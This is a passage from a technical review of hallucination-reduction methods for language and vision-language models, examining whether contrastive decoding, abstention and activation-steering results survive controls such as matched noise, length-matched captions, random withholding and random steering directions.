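| InternVL3 | SID | 90.6% | 87.6% | 66.0% | 56.2% |
| InternVL3 | ICD | 51.8% | 61.5% | 46.0% | 49.7% |

Bendre and colleagues stress that every method amplified more than half of the hallucinated words in the captions. But those words are a biased sample, because a hallucinated word that the contrast suppresses is less likely to appear in the caption. The top ten are a fairer sample, and the amplified share there is lower in every row.

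Counting positive differences is also a poor measure, because adding the same number $c$ to every token's score changes nothing:

$$\frac{e^{z(y)+c}}{\sum_w e^{z(w)+c}} = \frac{e^c\, e^{z(y)}}{e^c \sum_w e^{z(w)}} = p(y)$$

If the weakened run scored every token three points lower than the normal run, every token would count as amplified, but the contrast would not change their relative probabilities. A similar shift may explain why SID amplifies about nine in ten of both the real and the hallucinated object words in InternVL3's captions. The important comparison is whether real words gain more than hallucinated ones.

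SID does well by that standard, amplifying real words more often than hallucinated ones in all six comparisons, by 3 to 20 points. In the top ten on LLaVA, it works fully as intended, amplifying most real words and suppressing most hallucinated ones. VCD amplifies hallucinated words more often than real ones in the captions of all three models, and makes little distinction in the top ten. ICD also mostly favours hallucinated words. Bendre and colleagues' claim that the adjustment carries no hallucination signal therefore holds for VCD and ICD, but not for SID.

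Favoring real words doesn't seem to help SID much, though. On Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, its captions contained more hallucinations than those from the plausibility constraint alone. The comparison between words is also less reliable because it pools words from different steps, and the gap between the weakened and normal runs may vary from step to step.

### Replacing the contrast with noise

A structureless control tests whether the content of a correction matters or only its size. Bendre and colleagues replaced the contrast with random numbers from a bell curve with the same mean and spread as the method's own corrections. They kept the plausibility constraint and averaged each result over three runs. The table also includes the scores of two runs with no contrast. Lower scores are better.

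| Run on LLaVA-1.5-7B | CHAIR$_s$ | CHAIR$_i$ |
|---|---|---|
| VCD | 57.2 | 17.4 |
| Noise matched to VCD | 51.4 | 14.1 |
| SID | 51.8 | 15.0 |
| Noise matched to SID | 51.5 | 15.0 |
| Constraint alone | 53.4 | 16.3 |
| Greedy | 50.0 | 13.9 |

The noise clearly beats VCD and matches SID. How much this means depends on whether the noise was one random number per step or a separate one for every candidate token. The paper's description, "sampled independently at each generation step", could mean either. If it was one number per step, the noise cancels in the softmax, as shown above, and the control is only the plausibility constraint.

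With a separate number for each token, the noise does change the output. But it makes sampling slightly more random, so it should do no better than the constraint alone. Yet both noise runs have a CHAIR$_s$ about two points lower. This difference is about the size of the standard error, so it could be chance. Or the runs may have picked the highest-scoring token after adding the noise instead of sampling, which would keep them close to greedy decoding.

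On any of these readings, the control shows that VCD's contrast does worse on captions than a run without useful information, which the comparison with the constraint alone had already shown. It shows little about noise itself. A cleaner control would shuffle the method's actual corrections among the candidates at each step, which would keep their sizes and break only the link between each correction and its word.

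### A random-layer control that DoLa passed

Results from a structureless control can also support a method. In *DoLa*, Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023) applied contrastive decoding to text-only models by contrasting the last layer with an earlier layer of the same run. They reasoned that facts enter the prediction in the later layers. In their example about the capital of Washington state, "Seattle" is plausible at every layer, while the correct "Olympia" gains probability only in the higher ones. Subtracting an early layer's predictions should therefore favour "Olympia".

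For each token, DoLa chooses the early layer whose predictions differ most from those of the last layer, within a range of layers picked on validation data. To test this rule, Chuang and colleagues replaced it with a random choice of layer. They used FACTOR, a benchmark in which the model has to give the highest probability to the only factual one of four continuations of a passage. The table shows accuracy on its news and Wikipedia passages. The last column comes from a variant that uses one fixed layer, picked on the other set of passages.

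| Model | Unmodified (news, Wikipedia) | Random layer | DoLa | Fixed layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 58.3, 58.6 | 60.0, 59.6 | 62.0, 62.2 | 62.5, 62.7 |
| LLaMA-13B | 61.1, 62.6 | 53.8, 54.8 | 62.5, 66.2 | 63.6, 65.8 |
| LLaMA-33B | 63.8, 69.5 | 61.4, 66.1 | 65.4, 70.3 | 66.2, 71.3 |
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6, 72.2 | 62.1, 67.2 | 66.2, 72.4 | 67.5, 73.5 |

DoLa beats choosing the layer at random in all eight comparisons, by 2 to 11 points. For the three larger models, a random layer does worse than the unmodified model, so the gain depends on which layer is subtracted. At 7B, however, a random layer does better than the unmodified model and provides between a quarter and a half of DoLa's gain.

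The control shows that the choice of layer matters, but it doesn't show that DoLa's rule for choosing the layer matters. A fixed layer was more accurate than DoLa in seven of the eight comparisons. Chuang and colleagues prefer DoLa's changing layer because the best fixed layer varies between datasets and takes more validation runs to find.

*Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai, 2026) retested DoLa on FACTOR with ten models, including the original four. Accuracy rose in 16 of 20 comparisons, stayed the same in one and fell in three. LLaMA-65B lost 1.7 points on Wikipedia passages, where the original gain had been only 0.2, and Gemma-2-2B fell from 67.7% to 46.5% on news. Sakai et al. didn't repeat the random-layer control.

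Their own experiments come close to one, though. They replaced DoLa's rule with rules based on attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each earlier token. One rule picks the layer with the most spread-out attention, and another picks the layer with the most concentrated attention. On the four LLaMA models, the scores of these opposite rules never differ by more than 0.6 points, and both rules do about as well as DoLa or better. Both chose from the same range of early layers for these models. This suggests that the range matters more than the choice within it, and that the random control may have done badly because it drew from outside that range. A random choice within DoLa's own range would settle this.

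### Would a better weakened run help?

One possible explanation for all these results is that VCD, ICD and SID build their weakened runs badly. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Decoupling Contrastive Decoding* that hand-designed distortions, such as noise on an image, may not resemble the hallucinations that models produce. VCD's low selectivity supports this argument.

Their method learns the distortion instead. It trains a copy of the projector, the component that translates the image into a form the language model can read, on datasets that pair correct and hallucinated responses to the same image. The training makes the hallucinated responses more likely, and the weakened run uses the trained copy. The method therefore isn't purely an inference-time one, but the contrast works the same way.

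Chen and colleagues report a useful control in which the weakened run sees a different, randomly chosen image. This control still removes information about the right image but uses nothing learned about hallucination. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B (higher is better). MM-Vet consists of open-ended questions about images, HallusionBench contains questions with misleading visual details, and SEED-Bench tests general understanding.

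| Weakened run | POPE accuracy | MM-Vet | HallusionBench | SEED-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.73 | 23.7 | 39.22 | 58.57 |
| Noisy image | 85.67 | 24.4 | 39.01 | 56.98 |
| Random other image | 86.13 | 25.1 | 37.01 | 57.39 |
| Learned distortion | 86.25 | 29.4 | 40.17 | 58.60 |

On POPE, the learned distortion gets about four more questions right out of 3,000 than a random image does, so learning adds almost nothing. (The paper labels these as adversarial scores, but they match its results for the popular version.) On MM-Vet, the learned distortion scores 4.3 points higher than the random image, which is the best evidence that its content matters. But the gain depends on the training data. Training on the other three datasets gave MM-Vet scores between 25.1 and 26.1. Direct preference optimization, a standard way to train a model on preference pairs, reached 29.7 with the same data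 that gave the learned distortion 29.4.

The paper reports neither yes-rates nor a comparison with a constant, but one can calculate the yes-rates from its accuracy and F1 scores. On POPE's random version, the method found about 31 more present objects than ordinary LLaVA and made about two fewer false claims, which a threshold shift can't explain. On the adversarial version, it found about 40 more present objects but made about 36 more false claims, which looks like a push towards "Yes".

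The comparison with VCD may also be unfair. The learned method always takes the most likely token (greedy decoding), while the VCD accuracy on the random version, 87.73%, is identical to the figure Leng and colleagues obtained by sampling. With greedy decoding, their VCD reached 88.49%, more than the learned method achieved with three of its four datasets. Chen and colleagues claim to capture real hallucinations, but they don't measure selectivity, which would test that claim.

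Jiang, An and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion*, keep a hand-designed distortion but aim it at the object in question. Their method, positive-and-negative decoding (PND), uses a separate model called BLIP to find the parts of the image that are relevant to the question. One extra run strengthens those parts and another corrupts them. With $z_+$ and $z_-$ for the scores from these runs, the new score is

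$$z_{\text{PND}}(y) = z(y) + 2.2\,z_+(y) - 0.4\,z_-(y)$$

If all three runs agreed, this would multiply every score by 2.8, which has the same effect on sampling as lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.36. PND also uses a strict plausibility constraint ($\beta = 0.5$). A fair baseline therefore has to be much less random than plain sampling.

The paper reports that PND raised LLaVA's accuracy on COCO-adversarial from 78.5% to 84.0%, and it describes the 78.5% baseline as greedy decoding. But the supplement to *Breaking the Illusion* lists a separate greedy baseline at 83.7%, close to what Yin and colleagues measured, so the 78.5% presumably comes from sampling. The last two columns below are calculated from the published precision and recall.

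| Run | Accuracy | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main baseline | 78.53% | 72.1% | 15.0% |
| Greedy | 83.66% | 76.2% | 8.9% |
| PND, sampled | 84.03% | 76.7% | 8.7% |
| PND, always the top token | 84.70% | 77.5% | 8.1% |

Greedy decoding alone provides over 90% of the reported gain. It also beats both partial versions that Jiang and colleagues tested to show that each extra run contributes. Accuracy was 83.1% with only the strengthened image and 82.2% with only the corrupted one.

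The remaining gain is small. When both runs take the top token, PND finds about 20 more present objects and makes about 11 fewer false claims, so it does more than move the threshold for answering yes. But the extra information could come from BLIP, and the researchers tuned PND's settings on part of POPE.

PND's closest equivalent to a structureless control corrupts the whole image without regard to the object. Accuracy was 82.2% with this control and 84.0% with the targeted version. But the control also used a different kind of corruption, including colour changes, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the targeting. Applying the targeted version's corruption to a random region of the same size would isolate that effect. Jiang and colleagues don't report this test, or any test of selectivity or matched noise on the scores.

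## Does the model make fewer mistakes, or only fewer statements?

A method can lower a hallucination score by making the model state less, through shorter captions or more refusals. Controls for this compare the method with an unmodified model that makes equally few statements.

### Why shorter captions score better

Suppose every object in a caption has the same chance $q$ of being absent from the picture, independently of the others. A caption with $n$ objects then contains at least one hallucination with probability

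$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

If each object a caption mentions has an independent 10% chance of being absent from the image, the chance that the caption contains at least one hallucinated object is 34% for four objects and 57% for eight. CHAIR$_s$, the share of captions with a hallucinated object, therefore rises with caption length even if the model is equally reliable throughout. CHAIR$_i$, the share of mentioned objects that are absent from the image, would stay at 10%.

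In practice, models become less reliable as they generate more text. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention*, plotted where objects appear in generated captions. Hallucinated objects became more common towards the end and real ones rarer, probably in part because errors lead to further errors. When the researchers removed the hallucinated objects from the second sentence, later sentences contained fewer hallucinated objects and more real ones.

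*Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* shows how large the effect of length can be. Its method has two parts, both restricted to 32 attention heads linked to hallucination. One is an adapter, a small trained addition to the model. The other is a controller that lowers the scores of object words during generation whenever those heads direct little attention to the image. The table gives results on 400 photographs with three limits on caption length.

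| Token limit | Run | Words per caption | CHAIR$_s$ | CHAIR$_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | Unmodified | 49.5 | 28.0% | 10.7% |
| 64 | Controller alone | 49.3 | 26.8% | 10.5% |
| 64 | Adapter and controller | 27.9 | 21.5% | 9.1% |
| 80 | Unmodified | 60.8 | 36.5% | 13.8% |
| 80 | Controller alone | 62.1 | 31.0% | 14.1% |
| 80 | Adapter and controller | 29.6 | 23.0% | 9.6% |
| 128 | Unmodified | 84.2 | 51.3% | 17.9% |
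| 128 | Controller alone | 83.9 | 49.3% | 17.3% |
| 128 | Adapter and controller | 43.7 | 21.5% | 9.2% |

Lowering the token limit from 128 to 64 nearly halves the unmodified model's CHAIR$_s$. If its captions name objects at a steady rate per word, about 28% of the objects named after the first 64 tokens are hallucinated, compared with 10.7% of those named in the first 64.

In the study's main comparison, the full method lowered CHAIR$_s$ from 37.0% to 23.0%. But it also roughly halved caption length, and object recall (the share of objects in the picture that the caption mentions) fell from 0.78 to 0.70. The adapter probably caused most of the shortening, because its training rewarded human-written MSCOCO captions, which are much shorter than LLaVA's own.

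The token limits were meant to test whether length explains the gain. At 64 tokens a relative reduction of 23% remains, and the researchers conclude that the gain can't come entirely from generating less. That doesn't follow, because the captions still differed in length under the same limit, averaging 49.5 words for the unmodified model and 27.9 with the method.

The controller alone is easier to judge because it hardly changes the length. It lowered CHAIR$_s$ by 1 to 6 points and left CHAIR$_i$ almost unchanged. VCD kept the length within about a word of the unmodified model's and raised CHAIR$_i$ at all three limits.

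In a further control, the researchers trained the same kind of adapter on 32 randomly chosen heads in the same layers. On a separate set of 200 photographs, CHAIR$_s$ was 40.0% with the random heads, no better than the unmodified model, and 10.0% with the selected ones. The choice of heads therefore matters, but possibly because those heads affect how much the model writes. The researchers say this control doesn't show that the model uses the image better.

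### Is a rate per token enough?

A common way to adjust for length is to divide by it. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Dynamic Alignment Compensation for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models*, for a method that works entirely at inference time. When a token's internal state changes sharply from one layer to the next, the method adds back a fraction of the earlier state. It also pulls the state for each new token towards the previous token's if the two differ too much.

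On LLaVA-1.5, CHAIR$_s$ fell from 47.6% to 28.2%. The average caption shrank from 99.7 tokens to 88.9, and recall fell from 80.6% to 72.0%. Yu and colleagues therefore counted hallucinated objects per 100 tokens in two ways:

| Rate per 100 tokens | Unmodified | With the method |
|---|---|---|
| All captions pooled | 1.12 | 0.58 |
| Average of each caption's own rate | 1.03 | 0.66 |

They conclude that the improvement isn't simply a result of shorter output. This is probably right, but a rate per token doesn't fully remove the effect of length. For example, a hypothetical 100-token caption might average 0.2 hallucinated objects in its first half and 0.8 in its second, a rate of 1.0 per 100 tokens. Removing the second half would leave 0.2 objects in 50 tokens, lowering the rate to 0.4 per 100 tokens, although the remaining words are unchanged.

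The two rates in the table suggest that LLaVA's captions follow this pattern. Pooling gives long captions more weight than averaging does, so the pooled rate can be higher than the averaged rate only if longer captions contain more hallucinations per token. The pooled rate is higher for the unmodified model but lower when the method is applied.

Counting objects gives a stronger argument for the method. The published figures imply about 1.12 hallucinated and 7.3 real objects per caption without the method, and 0.52 and 6.5 with it. If shorter captions alone explained the drop in hallucinations, over half of the hallucinated objects would have to be in roughly the last tenth of the text. They probably do cluster there somewhat, but hardly that much. About 45% of the objects that disappeared were hallucinated, compared with the 13% expected if objects were deleted at random. The method still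 removed slightly more real objects than hallucinated ones.

### Cutting each caption to the same length

For each photograph, the stricter control cuts the longer of the two captions (the unmodified model's or the method's) to the length of the shorter one, then scores both sets of captions. It uses the saved captions, so it requires no new model runs.

Matching description length for each photograph is better than matching the average, because a method might drastically shorten its descriptions of a few crowded scenes and leave those of simple scenes alone. This would remove many hallucinations with little change in average length.

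*Targeting the Attention Heads* lists a fully length-matched comparison as the most important missing control, but its figures allow a rough estimate of the result. The two closest runs in length are the method with a 128-token limit, which averages 43.7 words and has a CHAIR$_s$ of 21.5%, and the unmodified model with a 64-token limit, which averages 49.5 words and has a CHAIR$_s$ of 28.0%. The unmodified model's CHAIR$_s$ is close to 0.6 points per word at every limit, so at 43.7 words it would score about 25%, 3 or 4 points worse than the method. With 400 photographs, each score has a standard error of about 2 points.

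At the 64-token limit, the same calculation gives an unmodified caption cut to 27.9 words a CHAIR$_s$ of about 16%, better than the method's 21.5%. Extrapolating that far is risky, though, and the method's own scores are inconsistent. Under greedy decoding a higher limit can only add text, so CHAIR$_s$ can't fall, yet it drops from 23.0% at 80 tokens to 21.5% at 128. Something else presumably differed between those runs.

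Cutting captions to the same length can also be unfair to a concise method. A 28-word caption that covers the whole scene may name more objects than the first 28 words of a rambling one, which gives it more chances to be wrong. The comparison therefore needs to measure recall as well. A method that names as many real objects and fewer absent ones in the same number of words has improved the caption. If it names fewer of both, the comparison is inconclusive, and one could instead cut the captions to an equal number of objects.

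### Withholding answers at random

For questions, the equivalent of a short caption is a refusal. Three quantities keep refusals apart from errors. Coverage $C$ is the share of questions that the model answers. Let $R$ be the share of those answers that are wrong. The error per question asked is their product:

$$E = C \times R$$

Huang recommends reporting all three, because a method with a lower $E$ may just answer fewer questions. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme case, in which one model answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy and another answers 80% with 90% accuracy. The first is wrong on 0.05% of all questions and the second on 8%, but the second gives nearly fifteen times as many correct answers. The second might also reach 99% accuracy if it answered only the 5% of questions on which its confidence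 was highest.

The simplest control withholds answers at random. Suppose the unmodified model answers everything and is wrong on a share $R_0$. If a coin toss decides which answers to withhold, the remaining ones are on average as unreliable as before, so the error per question falls to $C R_0$. A method's total gain then splits into two parts:

$$R_0 - CR = \underbrace{(1-C)\,R_0}_{\text{answering less}} + \underbrace{C\,(R_0 - R)}_{\text{fewer errors per answer}}$$

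A hypothetical model is wrong on 40% of questions. A method makes it answer only 70% of them, and its error rate over all questions falls by 15.5 points, to 24.5%. Randomly withholding the same share of answers would give $0.7 \times 40\% = 28\%$, so 12 of the 15.5 points come from answering less. The other 3.5 come from choosing which answers to withhold better than chance, assuming that the method leaves the remaining answers unchanged. Withholding only wrong answers would have lowered the error rate to 10%.

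### Truth and informativeness on TruthfulQA

Refusals can also hide an improvement. An early example is DoLa, a method that contrasts a model's last layer with an earlier one. In 2023, Chuang and colleagues tested it on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. A grading model judged separately whether each answer was true and whether it was informative. "I have no comment" counts as true but uninformative.

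The table gives their results for the original LLaMA models without and with DoLa. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Model | True | Informative | Both | Informative answers that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 30.4%, 42.1% | 96.3%, 98.3% | 26.9%, 40.8% | 72%, 58% |
| LLaMA-13B | 38.8%, 48.8% | 93.6%, 94.9% | 32.4%, 44.6% | 65%, 53% |
| LLaMA-33B | 62.5%, 56.4% | 69.0%, 92.4% | 31.7%, 49.1% | 54%, 47% |
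| LLaMA-65B | 50.2%, 54.3% | 84.5%, 94.7% | 34.8%, 49.2% | 59%, 48% |

With DoLa, LLaMA-33B's share of true answers fell by 6.1 points, while its share of answers that were both true and informative rose by 17.4 points. The model replied "I have no comment" to 38.1% of the questions without DoLa and to 8.2% with it. When the model was asked about the effects of red shoes, for example, its reply without DoLa was "I have no comment," which counted as true. With DoLa, it answered that red shoes make it harder to hide, which the grader marked false.

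Random withholding lets us compare the two runs at the same rate of informative replies. If we withheld DoLa's informative answers at random until only 69.0% of its replies were informative, about 68% of its replies would count as true, compared with 62.5% for the unmodified model. So DoLa made the answers more reliable on this test, although the truth score alone gives the opposite impression.

Contrastive decoding with a separate small model, however, raised LLaMA-33B's truth score from 62.5% to 81.5% with only 45.0% of its answers being informative. Randomly withholding the unmodified model's answers until only 45.0% were informative would have raised its truth score to about 76%, a gain of roughly 13 points compared with 19 for contrastive decoding.

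Contrastive decoding's published joint score of 36.7% for LLaMA-33B also looks too high. That score equals the product of the average truth and informativeness scores, $0.815 \times 0.450$, and the joint scores for the 13B and 65B models also equal the products of their averages. For DoLa and the unmodified models, the joint score is lower than the product. Multiplying the averages can overstate the joint score because refusals count as true but uninformative. A model that refuses half the questions and answers the rest falsely is 50% true and 50% informative, which gives a product of 25% even though no answer is both. If contrastive decoding followed the same pattern as the other runs, its real joint score for LLaMA-33B would be around 27%, below the unmodified model's 31.7%.

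### Steering a model towards declining

Some methods are designed to produce refusals. Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) used activation steering to create training targets for one such method, CASAL. They sampled ten answers to each question and labelled the question "known" if at least seven were correct and "unknown" if at least seven were wrong. They used the difference between the model's average internal states for the two groups as a steering direction. They then trained part of one layer to reproduce the steered states, so the model needs no steering when it runs.

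Their hallucination rate is the share of unknown questions that the model tries to answer. A model that refuses everything would score a perfect 0%, so the measure means little without the results on known questions. The table shows both, before and after training. The last column shows how many known questions the original model would still answer if it withheld answers at random until its hallucination rate matched the trained model's.

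| Test set | Unknown questions attempted | Known questions answered | Known questions answered with random withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, web questions | 50.7%, 32.4% | 92.1%, 88.3% | 58.8% |
| PopQA, second group | 74.4%, 23.4% | 81.8%, 80.9% | 25.8% |
| WorldCuisines, with images | 72.4%, 33.3% | 86.1%, 74.6% | 39.7% |

CASAL does far better than random withholding on all three. On PopQA, it removed two thirds of the attempts to answer unknown questions and hardly any of the attempts to answer known ones. If a refusal counts as a "yes" in signal detection, sensitivity rose from about 0.3 to 1.6. On TriviaQA, it rose only from 1.4 to 1.6, so a large part of the change there was that the model refused more readily.

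Accuracy on known questions fell in two of the three tests, from 95.8% to 90.1% on TriviaQA and from 91.1% to 84.3% on PopQA, but rose from 76.7% to 90.4% on WorldCuisines. These figures seem to leave out refusals, because the original accuracy and refusal rate on PopQA add up to more than 100%. In another set of results in the same paper, TriviaQA accuracy is almost unchanged at 95.3%, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

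The labels also make the task easier than ordinary use, because questions that the model gets right four to six times out of ten belong to neither group, and it is hardest to know whether to answer those. Steering is not the only way to get such results, since ordinary fine-tuning brought the hallucination rate on PopQA to 24.0% with a similar number of refusals. Yang and colleagues also compared CASAL with steering during generation, which reduced attempts at unknown questions about as much but lowered accuracy on questions the model had previously answered correctly.

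Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. No*, steer the model at inference time without changing its weights. They use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks the model's internal state into many features, of which only a few are active at once. They look for features that are active when the model correctly declines a question, and others that are active when it correctly answers one. While the model reads the prompt, they strengthen the declining features and weaken the answering ones. A gate makes the steering stronger when the declining features are already active.

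The test used LLaVA-1.6 on UNK-VQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about images, some of which can't be answered from the image. Every question has "Unanswerable" as an option. The comparisons include an answer-balancing control, which adds a constant to the score of the "Unanswerable" option, and dense steering, which shifts the model's internal state directly, without the autoencoder.

Random withholding replaces a random share $w$ of the unmodified model's replies with "Unanswerable". This lowers accuracy on answerable questions from 37.5% to $37.5\% \times (1-w)$ and raises correct refusals from 33.2% to $33.2\% + 66.8\% \times w$. For each method, the last column uses the $w$ at which random withholding matches the method's accuracy on answerable questions.

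| Run | Answerable questions correct | Unanswerable questions declined | Declined with random withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 37.5% | 33.2% | 33.2% |
| Constant added to "Unanswerable" | 31.2% | 43.3% | 44.4% |
| Threshold on log-probability | 31.1% | 44.8% | 44.6% |
| Dense steering | 33.1% | 45.2% | 41.0% |
| *Dr. No* | 31.5% | 50.3% | 43.9% |
| Prompt that encourages refusal | 6.1% | 93.8% | 89.1% |

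*Dr. No* raised correct refusals by 17.1 points, but random withholding accounts for 10.7 of them. The remaining 6.4 points are the largest advantage over random withholding in the table. Dense steering has an advantage of 4.2 points, so the autoencoder may add little to steering itself. The constant and the confidence threshold do no better than random withholding.

Hasanov and colleagues rank the methods by the harmonic mean of the two accuracies so that a method can't win by refusing everything, and the refusal prompt gets only 11.5%. But random withholding can still raise the harmonic mean from 35.2% to about 36.7%, compared with 38.7% for *Dr. No*.

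A second benchmark, MM-UPD, pairs each solvable question with an unsolvable version and gives credit only if the model answers the first and declines the second, so blanket refusal scores zero. *Dr. No* beat the constant when the question didn't fit the image (57.6% to 39.6%) and when the options didn't fit the question (45.5% to 43.5%). When the right answer was missing from the options, the constant scored higher (37.5% to 30.2%).

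The text-only results are better. On three sets of mathematical problems, the small model Qwen3.5-2B lost 2.1 points on answerable problems and declined 88.2% of the unanswerable ones, up from 71.0%. Withholding answers at random, with the same loss on answerable problems, would have raised that figure to only 72%. On MuSiQue, however, where the model has to combine several facts from a text, steering gave a worse balance between answering and declining than a simple baseline.

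### When is a refusal a gain?

Supporters of these methods reply that a well-placed refusal is itself an improvement, since a confident false answer can do more harm than none. The reply is reasonable, and one can state what "well-placed" requires. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 point, a refusal 0, and a wrong answer costs $k$ points. If a model withholds answers at random, its average score is

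$$C\,[(1 - R_0) - kR_0]$$

This is proportional to coverage, so the best policy is to answer everything if the bracket is positive and nothing if it is negative. Random withholding therefore never beats the better of these two policies, and a method that only matches random withholding has no value. A useful method has to withhold wrong answers more often than right ones.

Even then the benefit depends on $k$. In the invented example, the method lost 14.5 correct answers per 100 questions and avoided 15.5 wrong ones. If $k = 1$, this raises the score per question only from 0.20 to 0.21. That trade would not be worthwhile for a quiz, though it might be for medical advice.

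Zhang and colleagues provide good evidence that a model can decline mainly the questions it would otherwise get wrong. They tested three language models on three sets of factual questions. One of their methods, TruthRL, trains a model with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for an error. On average, the original model had wrongly answered 84.3% of the questions that the trained model declined. If the trained model had declined questions at random, this share would have been close to the original model's overall error rate, which was between 50% and 60% according to their figures.

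But the original model could do equally well under a stricter control, which withholds its least confident answers until its coverage matches the method's. Zhang and colleagues measured confidence by semantic entropy, sampling several answers and checking how much their meanings differed. Of the answers withheld, 84.6% were wrong. When they used a cruder measure, the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, 59.5% were wrong.

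TruthRL still had a lower error rate among its answers than semantic entropy at the same coverage (26.9% versus 31.3%). Since the two methods were equally good at choosing what to withhold, the difference came from better answers to the questions TruthRL attempted. Zhang and colleagues then trained the model for accuracy alone and withheld answers using a classifier based on its internal state. This gave an error rate of 26.0%, slightly lower than TruthRL's, without training the model when to refuse.

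## Would any change of the same size to the model's internal state do the same?

A large enough change to a model's internal state may alter its answers whatever the direction, so the basic control for activation steering is a change of the same size in a direction unrelated to the target behaviour. If the control reduces hallucinations just as much, the choice of direction doesn't explain the reduction.

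### How contrasting examples produce a direction

Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, built pairs of questions from shared templates. One question might ask who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, while its partner asks who wrote *Starlight Reverie*, an invented novel. A model should decline to answer the second question. They ran 64 such pairs through the small model Qwen3-4B, recorded its internal state at the last token of each question, and subtracted the average state for questions about real things from the average for questions about invented ones. The subtraction cancels whatever the paired questions share and leaves the average effect of asking about something unknown.

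Raj used the same subtraction but kept the question the same and varied the answer. For hallucination, one answer accepts a false premise or makes something up, and the other gives the facts.

The subtraction keeps every consistent difference between the two sets, including unwanted ones. If all the false answers were longer than the true ones, the direction would partly represent length. Itai and colleagues tested how much this matters by building a second set of directions from questions collected separately, without shared templates. At the same strength, these directions changed the model's behaviour less than the first set did, presumably because they partly represented irrelevant differences.

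### Four replacement directions

The weakest control replaces the method's change to the internal state with a random vector of the same length. Researchers draw each component of the vector from a normal distribution, then rescale the vector to that length. This control tests whether the size of the change is enough to explain the effect.

It may be too easy to beat. In a space with $d$ dimensions, the average size of the cosine between a random direction and any fixed direction is about

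$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi d}}$$

which is roughly 0.013 for the 4,000 or so dimensions of a typical 7-billion-parameter model, the value that Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) also give in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*. A random push therefore moves the state along any one direction that the model relies on by about 1% of the push's length. It may do almost nothing, and then beating it is no achievement.

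A random push can also be too destructive. Internal states vary widely in some dimensions and hardly at all in others. Suppose half the dimensions have a standard deviation of 1 and the other half 0.1. A random push of length $L$ puts half its squared length into the narrow dimensions, so it moves the state about $7L$ standard deviations, compared with $L$ for a push of the same length within the wide dimensions. The random push can leave the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, and the learned direction may then look good only because it does less damage. One remedy is to draw random directions with the same pattern of spread as the model's states, which researchers call covariance matching.

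The second control shuffles the labels by randomly choosing which example in each pair counts as positive, and keeps everything else the same. This tests whether any direction computed from these examples would work, since a shuffled direction still reflects their topics and format.

But shuffling removes less of the learned direction than one might expect. If $d_i$ is the difference for pair $i$ and $\varepsilon_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ at random, the shuffled direction is

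$$v' = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \varepsilon_i\, d_i$$

If all the differences were identical, $v'$ would be a shortened copy of the learned direction or its reverse, and rescaling would restore its full length. In general, the size of the cosine between the shuffled and learned directions is typically about the length of the average difference divided by the typical length of a single difference. If the average is half as long as a single difference, the cosine is typically around 0.5 or −0.5, compared with 0.013 for a random direction. Using more pairs doesn't bring the cosine closer to zero.

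The third control matches the disturbance to the output. One measures how far steering changes the next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts, then lengthens or shortens a random direction until it changes them equally. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the probabilities without steering, $p_0$, and with it, $p_\beta$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_0 \,\|\, p_\beta) = \sum_y p_0(y)\,\log\frac{p_0(y)}{p_\beta(y)}$$

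Lengthening the random push until it causes as much divergence as the method's push answers the objection that a random push does nothing, but it can worsen the problem of unusual states. For small pushes, divergence grows with the square of the length, so a random push that causes a hundredth of the divergence has to be made about ten times as long to match.

The strongest of the four controls uses features from a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that *Dr. No* used to find features for declining. The autoencoder provides thousands of directions that correspond to things the model represents. The experimenter picks some at random and scales them to the length of the steering direction. This tests whether any meaningful change of that size to the model's state would have the same effect. The control requires an autoencoder for the right model and layer, and a few of the features may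 be related to the behaviour. An easier variant uses directions that researchers built to steer other behaviours.

### Steering that beat three controls

Raj ran the first three controls in November 2026 on contrastive activation addition, the recipe described above. The study tested four models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on seven behaviours, including hallucination, refusal, agreeing with the user (sycophancy) and a preference for immediate reward. Each question had two possible answers, and the score was the probability of the one that shows the behaviour. A change in the intended direction counted as a gain. Raj chose each layer and strength on validation questions, then kept them fixed to measure the gain on new questions.

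Across 109 combinations of model, behaviour, layer and strength, steering gained an average of 12.4 percentage points of probability (0.124). Each control used 20 directions per combination. The table pools the published results for the four models. Its last column gives the share of combinations in which steering beat the 97.5th percentile of the control directions. Another control direction would exceed that percentile by chance 5% to 10% of the time.

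| Control | Average gain | Steering beat the 97.5th percentile in |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction, equal length | 0.001 | 96% |
| Shuffled labels | 0.001 | 72% |
| Random direction, equal KL divergence | 0.003 | 84% |

The averages near zero are weaker evidence than they seem. A random direction and its reverse are equally likely, and a small push one way has roughly the opposite effect of the same push the other way, so the average would be close to zero even if many individual directions had strong effects. Raj also steered most behaviours both up and down, so a general disturbance that always raised the score would count as a gain when steering up and a loss when steering down.

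The last column doesn't have this problem, and the learned directions still do better there. Shuffled labels were the hardest control to beat in that column, although random directions with equal KL divergence are meant to be stricter. This is probably because some shuffled directions resembled the learned ones.

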